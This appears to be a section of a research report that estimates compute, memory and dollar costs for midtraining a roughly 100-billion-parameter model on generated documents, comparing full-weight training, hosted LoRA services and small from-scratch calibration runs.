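Dense models use all their parameters for every token, so late training takes more compute. Training a dense model with 405 billion parameters, such as the largest Llama 3 model, on 2 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10²¹ operations. That is a fifth of what Tice and colleagues needed to pretrain a model from scratch, and 34 times what Nemotron 3 Super would need for the same text. At an assumed 400 teraflops per GPU, the run would take about 3,400 GPU-hours and cost about $15,000.

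Training memory depends on all of a model's parameters, not just the active ones. Full-weight training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages. A 405-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 6.5 terabytes, which fills 81 H100s of 80 gigabytes each. Trinity Large needs nearly as much, although it does about a thirtieth of the computation per token. Nemotron 3 Super needs about 1.9 terabytes, or 25 H100s.

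These are minimums, because the GPUs also have to store activations. In NVIDIA's example of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, activations took up 131 of the 199.5 gigabytes needed per GPU before any memory-saving measures. Recomputing activations when they are needed uses less memory but requires more computation.

Even a short run needs dozens of GPUs at once, with fast connections between them, and these can be hard to find. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out. Nebius rents H100s from $0.79 an hour on the condition that it can take them back at any time, but losing one machine stops a run that splits the model across all of them. These machines are better suited to evaluation, where each copy of the model runs independently.

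The UK AI Security Institute gave O'Brien and colleagues time on Isambard, a British academic cluster, so they did not have to rent compute. Many independent groups will find it easier to apply for computing time than to raise the money to rent it.

### The price of the documents

O'Brien and colleagues generated 1.19 million documents, totalling 705 million tokens. An open-weight model drafted each document and then rewrote it, so it produced at least twice as much text as the researchers kept.

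Suppose a study needs 1.5 million documents of 600 tokens each. With one draft and one rewrite, each document takes 1,200 tokens of output and might take 5,000 tokens of input, since the generator reads the universe context, its instructions and the draft. Nemotron 3 Super could write the whole set for about $700 at batch prices from Doubleword, which runs open-weight models for customers. OpenAI's *Pricing* implies about $37,000 for GPT-5.6 Terra and $165,000 for GPT-6 Astra, before any discount for reusing the same input.

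The choice of generator can therefore affect the budget more than training does. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency and directness mattered much more than realism, which suggests trying the cheap model first and spending some of the savings on filtering. An expensive model may still be worthwhile for subtler material, such as documents that explain the values behind a rule.

Generating a large set of documents can cost more than pretraining a small model. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens, mostly with small or inexpensive models. Generating the same number with GPT-5.6 Terra would cost $132,000 for the output tokens alone, compared with $90,000 for one of their full training runs.

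### LoRA through a hosted service

LoRA reduces memory much more than it reduces computation. The model still processes every token with its frozen weights and passes the error signal back through them. LoRA skips only the step that calculates changes to those weights, which saves about a third of the operations. But the frozen weights need only two bytes each and no optimiser state, so Nemotron 3 Super's weights take up about 240 gigabytes and fit on one machine with eight H100s.

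Customers of a hosted service don't have to manage GPUs. They send text to the service, which trains a LoRA adapter and charges by the token. The table compares autumn 2026 prices from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* with the cost of full-weight training, both for the 858 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used.

| Method and model | Active parameters | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, Nemotron 3 Super, measured GPU-hours | 12 billion | $3,100 |
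| Full weights, Nemotron 3 Super, at 320 teraflops | 12 billion | $240 |
| Hosted LoRA, gpt-oss-120b | 5 billion | $630 |
| Hosted LoRA, Inkling-Small (276 billion parameters) | 12 billion | $1,480 |
| Hosted LoRA, Qwen3.5-397B | 17 billion | $5,660 |

The hosted service costs about half of what O'Brien and colleagues achieved on a model with the same number of active parameters, but six times as much as well-tuned full-weight training. Prices also vary a lot between similar models. Thinking Machines charges $6.60 per million tokens for Qwen3.5-397B and $1.50 for its own Inkling 2 Small, though both have 17 billion active parameters.

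The price of hosted training hardly matters for small experiments. Apollo's standard run of 20.5 million tokens would cost about $15 on gpt-oss-120b, so hosted training is a good way to test whether a set of documents has any effect.

The service is less suitable for a study of fidelity. Most of the models it offers have already been trained as assistants, and the only base models have 9 and 35 billion parameters. Training an assistant on documents causes the damage described in earlier sections, and a low-rank adapter may not reproduce the effect of a broad change in the corpus. The service also withdraws models. In June 2026 it retired the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the latter of which several studies in this field used. A researcher who needs another control run a year later may be unable to do it there.

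### A budget for a model of about 100 billion parameters

Consider a study that adds documents to the base version of Nemotron 3 Super and asks how closely the result matches a changed corpus. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- Each standard run uses 300 million tokens of documents, 300 million tokens of replay data and 258 million tokens of conversations, and takes 690 GPU-hours. Other runs cost proportionally more or less.
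- There are four versions: the target documents, documents with the opposite message, documents on an unrelated subject, and replay data alone. The researchers midtrain each version three times, with different random seeds and samples of text.
- The dose test tries a third and three times as many documents, each with a replay-only control of the same length. The larger dose makes three passes over the documents.
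- Six models, three with the target documents and three with replay alone, go through reinforcement learning. Each makes 100,000 attempts of 4,000 tokens, and generating the attempts takes as long as training on them.
- The calibration consists of six small models pretrained from scratch, half on the original corpus and half on the changed one. They have 1.7 billion parameters and train on 100 billion tokens each, with costs scaled down from Tice and colleagues' runs.
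- Evaluating each of the 22 large models takes a day on eight GPUs.
- Pilot runs and failures add 30% to the GPU-hours.
- GPT-5.6 Terra writes the 1.5 million documents.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, 12 runs | 8,300 | $37,300 |
| Dose test, 4 runs | 4,000 | $18,200 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6 models | 3,900 | $17,400 |
| Small models from scratch, 6 runs | 5,400 | $24,200 |
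| Evaluation, 22 models | 4,200 | $19,000 |
| Pilots and failures | 7,700 | $34,800 |
| Documents | | $36,600 |
| Total | 33,500 | $187,500 |

This estimate leaves out salaries, data storage and any fees for a model that grades the answers. The costs of reinforcement learning and evaluation are the least certain, because long agentic tasks could easily use several times as many tokens. At the one-year contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, the total falls to about $115,000. Writing the documents with Nemotron 3 Super as well would lower it to about $80,000.

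The full budget is less than 3% of the cost of pretraining Nemotron 3 Super once. The researchers would also need to pay for a second M′ to distinguish the effect of the documents from ordinary variation between runs.

### What the fidelity checks add

The cheapest checks come after midtraining, and there is little financial reason to leave any of them out. Testing whether an effect survives contrary examples takes a few million tokens of fine-tuning, which costs about $30 per model at the speed assumed here. Truth probes and tests for unprompted mentions of the documents mostly need short evaluations.

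Repeating the midtraining is more expensive. With one run of each version, the main comparison would cost $12,400 instead of $37,300. Saving that money would be a mistake, because O'Brien and colleagues' results after reinforcement learning varied so much between midtraining runs. A study short of money should drop the dose test first.

Realistic post-training could cost far more than anything in the table. NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super on about 7 million examples, while O'Brien and colleagues used 200,000. If the examples in both sets were the same length on average, training on all 7 million would take about 7,300 GPU-hours, or $33,000 per model. Fine-tuning the twelve models in the main comparison would cost nearly $400,000, before any reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's examples are probably longer, which would raise the cost.

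Comparing early and late training directly requires pretraining small models from scratch, and the cost rises steeply with model size. The table shows the price of six runs at three scales used in earlier studies.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | GPU-hours per run | Cost of six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 900 | $24,200 |
| 3 billion | 500 billion | 7,900 | $213,000 |
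| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 20,000 | $540,000 |

The smallest models are affordable, but calibrating only on them could wrongly suggest that the timing of training hardly matters. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of early training on AI risk dilemmas grew sharply between the first two of these scales. Adding a single pair of 3-billion-parameter models would cost about $71,000 and would at least show whether this advantage grows for the documents in question.

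Another option is to build on existing models. Tice and colleagues released their models and documents, so another group could pretrain the baseline again with a different random seed for about $90,000. This would give a first measure of how much two models trained on the same corpus differ by chance, which is the main thing missing from their comparison of early and late documents.
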